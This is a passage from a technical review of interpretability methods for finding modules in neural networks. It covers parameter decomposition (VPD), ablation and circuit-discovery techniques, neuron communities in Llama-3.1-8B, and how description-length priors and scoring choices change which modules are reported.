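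An unlimited adversary would make the test too strict. The 1,000 small effects in the example could be interference between features in superposition, which normally cancels out. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call all of those subcomponents important, so they make the adversary reuse its choices. In evaluation, it must use one set of choices for a whole batch of inputs, and in training its choices carry over from batch to batch. Noise that pushes the output up on one input will often push it down on another, whereas a systematic flaw does damage on many inputs. How much robustness to demand remains unsettled. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the network.

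VPD's other addition is a penalty on frequency. A rank-one piece can contain two unrelated mechanisms, for instance if one operates when the input lies along the read direction and the other when it lies in the opposite direction. Splitting the piece would not reduce the total number of uses, so SPD's penalty gives no reason to do so. VPD adds a term that is roughly

uses × log₂(1 + uses)

for each subcomponent. A piece with 1,000 uses then costs 9,967, while two pieces with 500 uses each cost 8,969 together. If both halves were necessary every time, splitting would instead double the cost.

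Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give a coding argument for it. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error each time the network uses it, so a subcomponent used more often needs more precise weights to keep the total error below a fixed limit. If the output error grows with the square of the rounding error, each weight needs ½ log₂(number of uses) bits, plus a constant. This is the BIC penalty per parameter, with uses in place of observations.

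### Merging subcomponents into components

A subcomponent lies in one matrix, but a mechanism may need several. VPD's optional last stage merges subcomponents into groups using an explicit description-length score:

1. Round each importance to 1 if it is above 0.01, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Count a group as important at a position in the text if any of its members is.
3. Add up the cost of the current grouping, Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ), where k is the number of groups, sᵢ the number of positions at which group i is important, and rᵢ its rank.
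4. Calculate how much merging each pair of groups would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
5. Choose a pair at random, with a probability that falls by a factor of e^(−0.2) for each place down the ranking, and merge it.
6. Repeat until one group remains, then go back to the point at which the change in cost crossed zero.

Step 5 selects the best pair with a probability of 18% and one of the best five pairs with a probability of 63%. The randomness is meant to avoid dead ends, as in the block-model search.

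The score is a weighted sum of two code lengths. The first is for a reader who already has the full dictionary of groups and needs only their names, at log₂ k bits per use. The second is for a reader who wants to understand one input without the dictionary and so needs the matrices themselves, whose code length is proportional to their rank. The parameter α sets the weight of the second length. The score again leaves out the bits needed to state the dictionary once.

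The change in cost from merging groups i and j is

ΔL = (S − sᵢ − sⱼ) log₂((k − 1)/k) + sᵢⱼ log₂(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log₂ k + α[sᵢⱼ(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ],

where S is the total number of uses of all groups. Here sᵢⱼ has to be the number of positions at which the merged group is important, meaning that i or j or both are. The paper defines the same symbol earlier as the number of positions at which both are important, which gives very different answers. The table shows two rank-one subcomponents with 100 uses each, k = 1,024 and α = 5. Kept apart, they cost 3,000 bits. The small first term of the formula, and the difference between k and k − 1, are left out.

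| Positions with both | Uses of merged group | Merged cost | Change | Change if sᵢⱼ counts only positions with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 2,400 | −600 | −1,400 |
| 50 | 150 | 3,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| 0 | 200 | 4,000 | +1,000 | −3,000 |

Under the earlier definition, every merge would appear to save bits, and two subcomponents that never act together would make the best merge of all. The merged group's count also agrees with the paper's own rule for equally frequent rank-one subcomponents, which is to merge them if

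α < [c / (1 − c)] × ½ log₂ k,

where c is the share of one subcomponent's uses that coincide with the other's. At c = 1/2 and k = 1,024 the limit is exactly 5, as in the middle row.

The rule ignores the first term of ΔL, the saving on the names of all the other groups. This saving is tiny per use but applies to every use in the dataset. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 205 of 9,972 subcomponents are important at each position, so an early merge saves about 0.03 bits per position. With α = 5, that is enough to justify merging two subcomponents that never act together, if each is important at fewer than about 0.3% of positions. A code with shorter names for common groups and longer names for rare ones would weaken this reason to merge.

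The method also compares importances only at the same position. The query and key parts of an induction head may be used at different positions, so the score could fail to show that they belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the merged components, because they found the subcomponents interpretable on their own. Their main results therefore concern pieces of single matrices and provide only indirect evidence about larger modules.

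### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The language model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 remained alive, meaning each had an average importance above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 of the living subcomponents, or 2.1%, at each position.

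Those 205 subcomponents contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights in the decomposed matrices. This saving applies to each input separately. Together, the live subcomponents contain 15 to 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from, so the whole dictionary is not clearly shorter than the weights it describes.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well different versions of the decomposed network predict new text. The last column shows how far into training the original network was when it had the same loss.

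| Version | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original network, but the short description used for each input is much less accurate. VPD could do better on the last two rows by training on them directly, but Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this because a decomposition could then match the network's outputs almost perfectly without capturing how the network computes them.

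The decomposition withstands only a short adversarial attack. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents can make the network's predictions confidently wrong, even when the adversary has to use the same choices for a whole batch. Some of this may be the interference that Bushnaq and colleagues want to ignore, but they also expect that a better method could be substantially more robust.

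One case study shows how much the length of an explanation depends on the test. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A search without an adversary for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted the bracket found one with only 14. That set failed completely once an adversary could vary the other subcomponents. For the closely related prediction after "< u", a search that included the adversary kept 162. The set of 14 left out most of the computation, but it did contain important parts, since removing two of its subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of the bracket to 0.046.

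The decomposition also found structure that a partition of attention heads would miss, because its attention subcomponents typically span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues say that two rank-one subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, capture a general tendency to attend to the previous token. The model uses both at nearly every position. The researchers add that several circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate with this method if the model used all of them everywhere or always used them together.

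To test whether the pieces are useful for editing, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They chose this behaviour because a few subcomponents seemed to handle it exclusively, so it is a favourable case.

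### What a short list of weights leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of this description "merely a proxy" for the length of a description of the computation, which includes what happens when the outputs of several subcomponents enter the same nonlinearity.

Suppose two subcomponents feed the same ReLU unit, one adding 3 and the other −2. The unit outputs 1. With only the first it would output 3, and with only the second, 0, so neither subcomponent's effect can be described without mentioning the other. If they fed separate units instead, each could have its own explanation. The code assigns the same description length to both arrangements because it counts two rank-one pieces either way.

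The rank limit and the frequency penalty are meant to keep each piece simple, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, and that activations should help choose among them. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight pieces at the same time. Each direction in the dictionary switches one weight piece on or off, and the active pieces must reproduce the output of their own matrix. VPD, by contrast, evaluates its pieces mainly by the network's final output, which may be many layers later.

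They compared the methods on one MLP matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a much larger language model than the one that VPD had decomposed. They gave a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is the rate for random guessing. VPD's pieces were also more redundant. The tokens that activate two pieces had an average overlap of 0.44 for VPD, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

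These results are a serious warning about applying VPD to larger models, but they do not test whole-network decomposition, because Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix at a time. The scores measure whether the pieces have recognisable meanings. ASPD drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the weights and survive ablation in many combinations, so a better score does not show that its pieces are closer to the network's mechanisms.

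### Decomposing only part of the behaviour

Decomposing only the weights that matter for certain inputs takes less compute than decomposing all of them. Running SPD or VPD on those inputs alone doesn't work well, because the inputs leave much of each weight matrix unconstrained. The resulting pieces can reproduce the network's outputs on those inputs and still have arbitrary effects on others.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, avoid this by training on two streams of data, one of target inputs and one of ordinary text. Each matrix has a set of rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all piece that holds the rest of the weights. On target inputs, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to be sufficient without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays in place. The penalty on importances applies on both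 streams but exempts the catch-all, which favors moving anything unused on the target inputs into the catch-all.

They applied this to the same four-layer transformer, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full one and produced 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 in use at each position. A network made of only those subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tested.

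They also decomposed a 12-layer transformer into 248 subcomponents using just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased its completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. Swapping the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np". Training had not optimised for such swaps, so this result is better evidence for the subcomponents than good reconstruction is. However, this is an easy case because both completions are short memorised sequences.

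The choice of target data affects what counts as one piece. For the same two prompts in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition used 1,708. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two pieces of a matrix can merge if they always act together, at constant strengths, on the target inputs. A narrow target can therefore give a shorter description by merging mechanisms that other inputs would separate.

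Redundancy is also a problem for every method that minimises the number of pieces in use. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number through either of two attention layers, so that each could replace the other. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts and left them in the catch-all. They found preliminary signs of the same omission in the CSS decomposition, but not in the one for numpy and pandas. Removing only the parts in the shortest sufficient description of a piece of knowledge can therefore leave a working copy in the network.

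## Testing proposed modules by ablation

Ablation tests a proposed division of a network by removing a part and observing what changes. To find circuits, researchers remove pieces one after another and keep those whose removal changes a chosen behaviour. They can also check a group found with a clustering algorithm or a description-length score by removing that group. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the score.

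### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

A part that is necessary or sufficient for one task is not necessarily specialised for it, because it could be necessary for every other task too. The usual evidence for specialisation is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first of two tasks and removing another part harms only the second.

Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks of 256 units on noisy evidence about motion and colour, with an extra input indicating which to report. They then divided each network's activity into a set of directions for motion, a set for colour, and a residual.

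| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion directions | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour directions | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the motion directions are necessary for the motion task. The motion and colour directions together are not fully sufficient, because removing the residual lowers accuracy by about 15 points on each task.

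The double-dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Its nominal maximum is 1, but in these networks it can't exceed about 0.37 unless an ablated network does worse than guessing, so 0.278 is a strong dissociation. Because this limit depends on chance accuracy, comparing indices between tasks with different chance levels would be misleading.

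### What to put in place of a part

Instead of setting a part's activation to zero or its average, experimenters can replace it with a resampled value, the activation the part had on a different input. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, overwrites one part's activation with its value on a contrasting "corrupt" prompt, and measures how much the output changes.

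The choice can change more than the size of the effect. Suppose a unit h equals 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the rest, and the network uses it only to compute

ReLU(h − 5) + ReLU(5 − h),

which is 1 in both cases. Setting h to zero changes the output to 5. Setting it to its average of 5 changes the output to 0. Resampling gives 4 or 6, so the output stays at 1. The output does need h to be near its usual values, but it doesn't depend on which of them h takes. Zero and the average both put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs. Resampling avoids that for one unit, though resampling several units separately can still produce combinations that never occur.

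Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the replacement reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Scores from studies that use different replacements are therefore hard to compare.

### Backups

A part can also look unimportant because other parts can do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel. On 100 prompts, the researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table shows how much the model's predictions changed, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

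| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Deleting these neurons one at a time would make it seem that none of them matters. A search for the smallest sufficient set would find two neurons and miss the four that can partly replace them. Redundancy varies between groups. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

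Trying every subset is feasible for six neurons, but a group of 128 has more than 10^38 subsets. VPD's adversarial ablation, described in the previous section, searches for damaging subsets instead of trying every one.

### Searching edge by edge

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) uses ablation to search for a circuit. It starts with the whole graph of attention heads and MLPs and works backwards from the output. It removes an edge if the model's score on the task stays within a tolerance of the original. The remaining edges form the circuit.

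When a network has backup components, the result of an ablation search depends on the order of removal. If an output is the larger of two identical signals, the search deletes whichever signal it tests first and then has to keep the other. Two runs could therefore return different circuits that both pass the same test.

ACDC also needs one run of the model per edge, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 edges. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients in a single forward and backward pass. Its score for the edge from u to v is

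(x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v,

where x_u is u's activation on the clean prompt, x′_u its activation on the corrupt one, and L the measure of performance.

The estimate assumes that the effect is linear in the activation. Suppose L rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, and that x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt one. Patching lowers L by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two activations. The gradient is 1 on a third of that interval and 0 on the rest, so with enough points the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the correct value. Seth and colleagues recommend this variant as the default.

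### A compression penalty inside the search

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, object that most of these methods judge components separately, although a circuit works as a whole. Their method adjusts all components at once and charges for the information that each one passes on. It gives every component a gate λ between 0 and 1 and replaces its activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the component's activations. The gates are the only thing the method trains. It minimises

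divergence from the original output + β × compression penalty.

This is a form of the information bottleneck, which looks for the representation that keeps as much information as possible about a target and as little as possible about everything else. The penalty is an upper bound on the information that gets through the gates. For a single activation, its average over inputs works out as

−ln(1 − λ) − λ(1 − λ),

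in natural units. That is zero for a closed gate, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5, 3.2 bits at 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.99. A component therefore stays open only if the output needs its information. (For several components, the formula in the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, apparently because of a sign error.)

The penalty resembles a description length, but the user chooses β, so the total is not the length of any particular message. The user also sets the size of the circuit, because the last step keeps a fixed number of the most open gates. Training needs no corrupt prompts, which can be hard to write for a new task.

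Bian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with two well-studied tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

When selecting edges, IBCircuit outperformed both ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks. When selecting whole attention heads, IBCircuit was better than the other methods at recovering the published circuit for indirect objects, but ACDC was better on the greater-than task. ACDC also reproduced the model's greater-than behaviour better when the circuit was small. Bian and colleagues suggest that IBCircuit does worse on this task because many answers are correct. On GPT-2 XL, IBCircuit outperformed edge attribution patching on indirect objects while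 keeping between 1.3% and 3.1% of the edges.

The penalty seems to contribute only part of this. Removing it from training made recovery of the indirect-object circuit slightly worse, whereas removing the divergence term made it much worse. The form of the penalty mattered more on the greater-than task, where penalizing the probability that a gate is open, instead of penalizing information, gave clearly worse circuits when they had more than about 20 heads. All these comparisons still evaluated the finished circuits with corrupt prompts, so the problem of choosing a replacement remains.

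### Lesion tests of clusters

Circuit searches start with a named behaviour. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) instead used ablation to check clusters that they had found without specifying a behaviour, in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between activations as edges, and split each cluster by layer. They then compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

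They measured a group's importance by how much accuracy dropped when they removed it. They measured coherence, meaning how far the neurons in a group deal with the same thing, in several ways. One was the difference in harm between the classes that the removal affected most and least. Another was how strongly a single image could activate the whole group when optimised to do so.

To combine the results across clusters, Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster among its random counterparts, turned the rank into a fraction p, and averaged −ln p. The average is about 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups, and higher if unusually many rank near the top. It can also be high when the typical cluster is unremarkable. For example, it would be 1.86 if half the clusters were more important than all 19 of their random counterparts and half were less important than all of them. Hod and colleagues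 therefore also reported how the average cluster compared with random groups, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 means no difference. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Importance, rank statistic | Importance, average | Spread between classes, average | Response to one image, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference from random | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
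| MNIST, fully connected | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

Clustering found some clusters that mattered far more than chance would predict, but in two of these four networks the average cluster mattered less than a random group of neurons. Removing a cluster also usually affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did, so the clusters were not specialised by class.

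Hod and colleagues consider the response to a single image the best evidence of coherence. This evidence was strongest in the CIFAR-10 networks when they clustered by activations, with averages of 1.33 and 1.38. But neurons in those clusters tend to be active together, so it isn't surprising that one image can activate them all. For clusters based on weights, the averages ranged only from 0.87 to 1.10. The results support using clustering to pick out groups for closer study, the purpose Hod and colleagues describe, but they don't support treating each cluster as a module.

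### When separate wiring leads to separate jobs

The two-digit network of Béna and Goodman shows that densely wired groups specialise only under further conditions. One of their measures of specialisation is an ablation test, in which they trained a new readout to name both digits from the two halves' activity, then blanked out one half. A half is specialised if blanking it ruins recognition of one digit and spares the other. Because the readout is new, the test shows where information about each digit is available, not necessarily what the original output relied on.

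An earlier version of the study used something closer to a sufficiency test. Béna and Goodman searched for the 5% of weights that could best recognise one digit with the rest switched off, and counted how many were in each half. This measure began to rise at lower levels of structural modularity than their other two, but it also stayed low until Q was around 0.4.

The later experiments varied the inputs, the size of the halves and the number of connections between them. When each half saw only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-connections. When both halves saw both digits, it depended mainly on the size of the halves, which specialised once neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits alone. Strongly correlated digits prevented specialisation because each digit gave a lot of information about the other. Specialisation also depended on the output.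 If the more confident half determined the answer, one half often learned to determine every answer and so had to recognise both digits.

Specialisation also changed while the network was running. With many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both halves began to specialise in the digit that was already visible. Ablations at different time steps could therefore suggest different divisions of labour. The graph of weights doesn't include the timing of the inputs or their correlation, so no code for that graph can reflect them.

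### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* applies the same kind of check to an 8-billion-parameter language model. For each of about 10 million prompts, the researchers estimated every MLP neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by a gradient, and recorded the top five neurons in each layer. They built a graph connecting neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then divided it into communities with the Leiden algorithm.

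They tested communities of up to 128 neurons on new prompts, replacing activations with zero. A community counted as explaining some of the model's layers on a prompt if it passed three tests:

- Removing the community's neurons from those layers changed the prediction by a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changed it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the community changed it by at most 0.2.

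In the last two tests, the researchers always kept a few neurons that influence a large share of prompts. They included the second test because a community would be trivially sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need. On "an" prompts, removing the six neurons described above gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053.

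At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in four or more layers on 8.7%, and in twelve or more on 3.3%. Some passes must be due to chance, since each prompt offers many combinations of communities and layers. In a smaller run, the real communities passed on 9.9% of prompts and communities with shuffled members passed on 2.9%. The method therefore finds real structure, but the pass rate for shuffled communities is too high to ignore.

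A community can also pass without being a sufficient circuit, because the test leaves all the attention heads and all other layers intact. The remaining 90% of prompts are not evidence against modules, because the method looks only at the last position in a prompt, can miss behaviours that are rare in its data, and assigns each neuron to only one community per partition. The best single partition covered 5.7% of prompts, and pooling six partitions of different fineness raised this to 10.3%. Pooling may have helped partly by letting communities overlap and partly by providing more candidates to test.

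### Units, rotations and linear maps

All the groups in these tests consist of whole neurons or larger components, which Saha and colleagues call the unit level. Their two alternatives are the orthogonal level, which uses a rotation and keeps the parts at right angles, and the linear level, which uses a general linear map. The linear map allows other angles, within a limit on how much it stretches the activity.

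The earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees shows how ablating individual units can miss a separation between features. The two units carry the signals a and b as h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2. The network recovers a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Setting h₁ to zero changes these outputs to (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which damages both signals equally. Setting h₂ to zero also damages both equally, so the only way to divide the two units into separate modules gives no dissociation. Removing the direction that carries a, however, erases a and leaves b unchanged.

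To find such directions in trained networks, Saha and colleagues looked for two sets from which simple readouts could produce the correct answers to two known tasks. They then ran the network on new trials with one set zeroed at every time step. In the tanh networks described earlier, only the rotation and the linear map clearly separated the two unrelated tasks. In networks with softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, groups of neurons already reached an index of 0.59. In the motion and colour networks, both neurons and rotations gave an index near zero, and only the linear map separated the tasks.

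A more flexible map is more likely to show a dissociation by accident. The training procedure also starts each flexible level from a stricter one and keeps the best version found, which favours higher values at the later levels. The controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. In the tanh networks, pairs of tasks that share most of their computation never scored above 0.002.

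Being able to read a signal from a direction did not show that the network used that direction. The single best predictive direction explained 77% of the variance in the motion evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Block models, normalised cuts and modularity all compare ways of grouping neurons, so they cannot find modules that lie along directions other than those of individual neurons. A better prior or a longer search would not help, because such modules are not among the candidates. Parameter decomposition can find them because its components can read and write along any direction.

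### No price for an extra part

Ablation has no built-in penalty for complexity. The whole network is always sufficient for its own behaviour, so an experimenter has to limit the size of a circuit with a tolerance, a threshold or a fixed number of components. Ablation also does not determine how many modules there are. In the Llama study, adding partitions could never lower the share of prompts explained. Going from six partitions to fourteen raised it from 10.28% to 10.37%, and the three tests do not determine whether that gain justifies the extra eight partitions.

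A description length would measure both a module's size and its divergence in bits. The divergence is the average extra length of a message that encodes the original model's next token using the altered model's predictions. In the "an" example, keeping two neurons gives a divergence of 0.07 and keeping all six gives 0.06, so the other four save about 0.014 bits per prompt. Naming those four out of 86,016 neurons takes about 66 bits. The six-neuron description is therefore shorter only after about 4,500 prompts, a rough figure because both divergences are rounded. With fewer prompts, the shorter description would leave out four neurons that ablation shows can partly replace the other two.

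## How priors and coding choices change the answer

A description length depends on its code, which the analyst has to choose before seeing the network. That choice can determine how many modules, if any, a method reports and how large they are.

### Five prices for one partition

The network with two layers of 8 units is a borderline case when its four blocks hold 12, 12, 2 and 2 edges. At one bit per unit for the partition, dividing each layer in half takes 67.8 bits and leaving the network whole takes 66.0, so MDL rejects the split. The result changes if the code allows only equal groups within a layer. A layer of 8 has C(8, 4) = 70 such divisions, so specifying one takes 6.1 bits instead of 8. The total for the split drops to 64.1 bits, below the 66.0 for the whole network, and MDL accepts it.

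Peixoto explains several priors for partitions and what each assumes. The table shows two of them applied to each layer of this network, alongside the codes above.

| Code for the partition | Partition, bits | Total with split | Total without | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled partitions equally likely | 38.1 | 89.9 | 104.1 | accepted by 14.2 |
| Equal halves | 12.3 | 64.1 | 66.0 | accepted by 1.9 |
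| One bit per unit, ignoring group names | 14.0 | 65.8 | 66.0 | accepted by 0.2 |
| One bit per unit | 16.0 | 67.8 | 66.0 | rejected by 1.8 |
| Number of groups, then sizes, then members | 23.9 | 75.7 | 72.0 | rejected by 3.7 |

If all partitions are equally likely, two groups take as many bits to state as one, so the length of the partition's description does not affect the comparison. This prior also favours many groups before any data arrive, because there are many more ways to form them. Of the 545,835 labelled partitions of 8 units, 91% have five groups or more. The code in the last row corrects this by making every number of groups equally likely, then every combination of sizes for that number. It needs more bits for equal halves but fewer for very unequal groups, which the equal-halves code cannot express at all.

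Swapping the names of the two groups within a layer changes the message but not the split, so a code that uses one bit per unit has four messages for the same split. Counting those four as one saves 2 bits, just enough to reverse the result.

These disagreements fade as layers grow. With 32 units per layer and the same densities, the split saves about 307 bits before counting the bits needed to describe the partition, which number at most 68 under any of these codes. Peixoto shows that once a prior allows for unequal group sizes, the most that further refinements can save grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes. The choice of partition prior therefore matters most for small networks and weak structure.

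### The resolution limit

Maximising modularity Q can merge modules that are obvious to the eye. Merging two groups raises Q whenever

edges between them > d₁d₂ / 2E,

where d₁ and d₂ are the groups' total degrees and E is the number of edges in the whole network. If the rest of the network grows while the two groups stay the same, the right-hand side shrinks. Once it falls below 1, a single edge between the groups is enough to merge them.

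Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, illustrate this with a ring of cliques, each joined to the next by one edge. If each clique has m nodes, merging neighbouring cliques raises Q once the ring has more than m(m − 1) + 2 cliques. For five-node cliques the limit is 22. In a ring of 30, Q is 0.876 with every clique separate and 0.888 with the cliques in pairs. For four-node cliques the limit is 14, which explains why merging began at 15 cliques in Hofman and Wiggins's test of Q.

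In a network with E edges, maximising modularity (Q) merges two modules with fewer than √(E/2) internal edges each if one edge joins them and each has one other edge to the rest of the network. The thresholded graph of the Dragon Hatchling language model has 46,820 edges, so the limit is 153. A group of 17 neurons with every possible connection has only 136 internal edges, so maximising Q could merge it with a similar group. If modules have more outside connections, maximising Q can merge much larger ones, with up to a quarter of the network's edges each.

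The experimenter controls E by deciding how much of the network to include. Q can separate a group in a graph of two layers but no longer separate it when the graph covers twelve, even though the group itself hasn't changed.

Flat block models have a similar limit because their table of edge counts grows with the square of the number of groups. At a fixed average degree, the number of groups they can detect grows only as √N, where N is the number of nodes.

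The flat prior treats all tables of counts as equally likely, which amounts to assuming no pattern in how groups connect. This assumption fits a layered network poorly, because most pairs of groups are in layers that do not connect. The nested prior learns the pattern instead, which raises the maximum number of groups to about N / log N for a network of N nodes. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 nodes then multiplies that maximum by about 60, compared with 10 under the flat prior. The flat model is a special case of the nested one, so the nested prior does little worse if the table has no pattern.

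### Imaginary observations

To use BDeu, the Bayesian score for dependency graphs, the user must choose the equivalent sample size α, the number of imaginary observations that the prior spreads over each probability table. α is part of the prior on the probabilities rather than the graph, but it changes which graph scores best.

Suppose again that two units, u and v, each fire on half of 100 inputs, and that they match on 60. BDeu rejects an edge between them by 1.2 bits with α = 1, but accepts it by 0.25 bits with α = 4 and by 0.7 bits with α = 8. A small α puts more prior weight on probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding an edge from u to v amounts to predicting that u nearly determines v. Matching on 60% of inputs fits that prediction poorly. A larger α puts more weight on probabilities near one half, which fits a weak dependence better.

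*On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure* (Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki, 2012) measured the effect on 20 standard datasets. Their exact search finds the best-scoring graph, so search failures cannot explain the differences.

| Dataset | Variables | Rows | α | Edges in the best graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 11 | 699 | 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Adult | 15 | 32,561 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 28, 29, 31, 33 |
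| Yeast | 9 | 1,484 | from 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 34,000 | every number from 0 to 36 |

The yeast range includes values that nobody would choose, but the ranges in the other two rows do not. Even among whole numbers from 1 to 10, the choice of value changed the best graph for 19 of the 20 datasets, and a dataset typically had about five different best graphs. The Adult data show that the best graph can change even when the sample is large.

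In the breast cancer data, raising α from 1.00 to 1.02 lowers the penalty for one new edge by only about a quarter of a bit, so the graphs with and without that edge must have been almost equally probable. The instability comes partly from reporting only the most probable graph when several others are almost as probable.

A larger α usually adds edges, but on one dataset, raising it from 50 to 55 removed one. On another, raising it from 2 to 3 kept the number of edges the same but changed which variables are independent in the graph. So even if a low and a high α give the same graph, a value between them may give a different one.

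### The price of rank

The clustering stage of VPD has its own α, which sets the weight on rank in the loss Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ). Here k is the number of groups, and group i has rank rᵢ and is used sᵢ times.

At α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length. Putting everything in one group makes log₂ k zero, so the description length is zero and no other grouping can have a shorter one. As α grows without bound, every component stays at rank one, except that pieces that always act together still merge.

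The condition for intermediate values follows from comparing two costs. Suppose two rank-one subcomponents have s uses each, and a fraction c of each one's uses coincide with the other's. Apart, they cost

2s(log₂ k + α).

Together they form a rank-two component that is in use whenever either piece is, or s(2 − c) times. The merged cost is

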